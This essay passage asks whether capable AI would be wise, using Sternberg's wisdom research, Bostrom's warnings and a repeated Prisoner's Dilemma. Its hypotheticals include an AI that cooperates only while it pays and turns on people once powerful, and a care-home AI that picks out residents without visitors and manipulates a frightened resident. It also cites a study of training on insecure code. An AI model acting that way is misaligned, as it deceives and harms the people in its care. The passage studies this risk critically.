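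A repeated version of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows when this works. Suppose two AI systems trade with each other. Each gains 3 per round if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, and a system that cheats an honest partner gains 5. A partner that has been cheated once will cheat in every later round. If *p* is the chance that each round leads to another, a system can expect to gain in total:

by staying honest: 3 ÷ (1 − *p*)

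by cheating from now on: 5 + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Honesty pays only if the chance of another round, *p*, is at least one half. When *p* is .90, honesty yields 30 and cheating 14, but when *p* is .20, honesty yields 3.75 and cheating 5.25.

So intelligence can lead a selfish agent to cooperate, and a more intelligent one might see the advantage sooner. But the agent has learned only that cooperation benefits it under certain conditions. An AI that became powerful enough to take what it wanted and would never need its partner again would be in the position of a trader in the last round. Bostrom warns that an AI that had cooperated for such reasons would turn on people as soon as its situation changed. A person who was wise in the ordinary sense would still treat the partner fairly in that position.

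Sternberg has also written about AI, though mostly about its effects on people. In *Human Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, Preiss and Sternberg (2025) worry that people who leave their thinking to machines will lose the ability to do it themselves. They cite a study of about 1,000 high school students. Those who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot did 48% better while they had it, but after losing access they did 17% worse than students who had never used one. Preiss and Sternberg also describe ethical reasoning as uniquely human, but offer little argument for this. The claim is doubtful if ethical reasoning means producing good moral arguments, since study participants preferred GPT-4o's arguments to other people's on most questions.

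Sternberg's stronger reason for doubting that machines are wise is his view that wisdom lies in what people do. In a 2026 symposium by Sternberg, Glück and Ferrari, he observes that many leaders presumably said wise things in tests and university classes, then served mainly themselves once they had power. If people can give wise answers and later act unwisely, a machine's wise answers don't guarantee that it will act wisely either.

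### Taking wisdom apart

In the symposium, Sternberg writes that researchers know of no general factor of wisdom comparable to *g*. Having some parts of wisdom therefore doesn't guarantee having the rest, so it makes sense to ask about each part separately. Suppose a company tells a highly capable AI to cut the costs of a care home for elderly people. How much wisdom would its capability give it for this job?

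The AI would probably know a great deal about life. In language models, knowledge of ethics seems to be part of general knowledge, and the AI would have read thousands of accounts of loneliness, grief and old age. But Sternberg holds that wisdom also depends on tacit knowledge, some of which people deliberately hide. He recalls advising an early graduate student to take the most prestigious job on offer, which turned out to be a bad fit. An AI that learns mainly from text could have the same kind of gap, though it could fill some of it through experience in the care home. Knowing about loneliness also doesn't make anyone want to relieve it, and the AI could use what it knows to work out which residents have no visitors who might complain.

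Handling uncertainty is useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI should tend to be fairly good at it. An AI that was far too confident about staff shortages would make expensive mistakes. But this isn't guaranteed. Accuracy and calibration were only weakly related in the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, and Bostrom points out that an agent has no reason to correct errors that will never hinder its goals. More importantly, uncertainty about facts is different from uncertainty about what is worth doing. A wise manager would have doubts about both, whereas the AI might estimate each resident's risk of a fall very precisely and never consider whether it ought to be cutting costs at all.

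A capable AI would also need perspective-taking, because it has to predict how residents, relatives and inspectors will react. People who imagine someone's distress often feel some distress themselves, which gives them a reason to help. That connection comes from human emotions, and it isn't reliable even in people. In the Austrian study, Berlin wisdom scores were unrelated to empathic concern. An AI could understand exactly how a frightened resident feels and use this to persuade her to accept a smaller room.

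Balancing interests is a skill as well as a matter of values, and a little arithmetic separates the two. Suppose one plan gains the owners 10 points and costs the residents 8, while a gentler plan gains the owners 6 and costs the residents 1. If *w* is the weight the AI gives to residents' interests compared with owners', the plans are worth:

harsh plan: 10 − 8*w*

gentler plan: 6 − *w*

The gentler plan is better whenever *w* is more than about .57. A more intelligent AI could estimate the effects of plans more accurately and think of better ones, perhaps even one that suited everybody. But when interests really conflict, the choice depends on *w*, and an AI that set *w* at zero would make no error in its calculations. Johnson and colleagues would object that points on a single scale can't represent some values, such as a resident's dignity. This makes the skill harder but leaves open whether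 the AI cares about dignity.

Moral aims are the part of wisdom least likely to come with capability, unless an AI develops them by reflecting on its goals or happens to benefit from cooperating. In the symposium, Glück suggests that wanting to work towards a greater good may be the hardest part of wisdom to train in adults, because people probably learn it early in life. A machine has no childhood, so its developers have to instil such aims in some other way. That could be easier than changing an adult, since developers can alter a model directly, but they have to do something besides making the model more capable.

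### What wisdom may require of intelligence

The analysis of 298 people tentatively suggests that wisdom requires some minimum of intelligence. If it does, an AI with good aims and little ability wouldn't be wise. It could mean well and still act unwisely, as Sternberg did when he advised his student. Put in charge of the care home, it might cancel a cheap cleaning contract out of concern for the cleaners and cause an outbreak of infection among the residents.

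People who expect capable AI to be wise can fairly say that more capability makes wisdom possible where it wasn't before, because every part of wisdom except the aims seems to depend on being able to understand, predict and compare. But this doesn't make capability sufficient for wisdom, just as good eyesight is required for a driving licence but isn't enough to get one.

Greater competence would also help an AI with bad aims. Johnson and colleagues hope that wiser machines would be more inclined towards the common good, because people with wise metacognition tend to be. This inference from humans to machines is uncertain. Their paper leaves open whether someone could turn wise AI to malicious ends, and whether greater wisdom would increase or reduce that risk. If "wise" covers only metacognition, the danger is clear, because metacognition would help a swindler too. Johnson and colleagues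 concede that building wise AI would add risks compared with halting all AI progress, but they recommend it because developers are increasing capabilities anyway.

### From what is possible to what is likely

Even if a capable AI could be unwise, most capable AIs might still turn out to be wise. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers who ignore the difference between what is possible and what is likely make hostile AI seem more probable than the arguments justify. Developers choose which AIs to build rather than picking at random from all possible minds, and they would rather sell a considerate assistant than a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi.

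Bostrom himself describes one way a machine could share human motives. If engineers made a digital copy of a person's brain, the copy might keep that person's values, though copying or later improvements could corrupt them. A language model isn't such a copy, but it learns from an enormous record of what people have thought and cared about. Defenders of the optimistic view can argue that it is therefore likely to learn ordinary decency along with grammar and facts. The best models do give considerate answers most of the time, which many readers of Bostrom's remarks about pi would not have expected in 2012.

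But a model may learn accurately what decency is without any lasting attachment to it. Training on insecure code made GPT-4.1's answers far more harmful without a detectable loss of general knowledge. If a few thousand examples can do that, the model's good behaviour didn't depend on its intelligence, and greater intelligence alone wouldn't have protected it. Correlations between people's test scores can't show how to train a model so that its good aims last.
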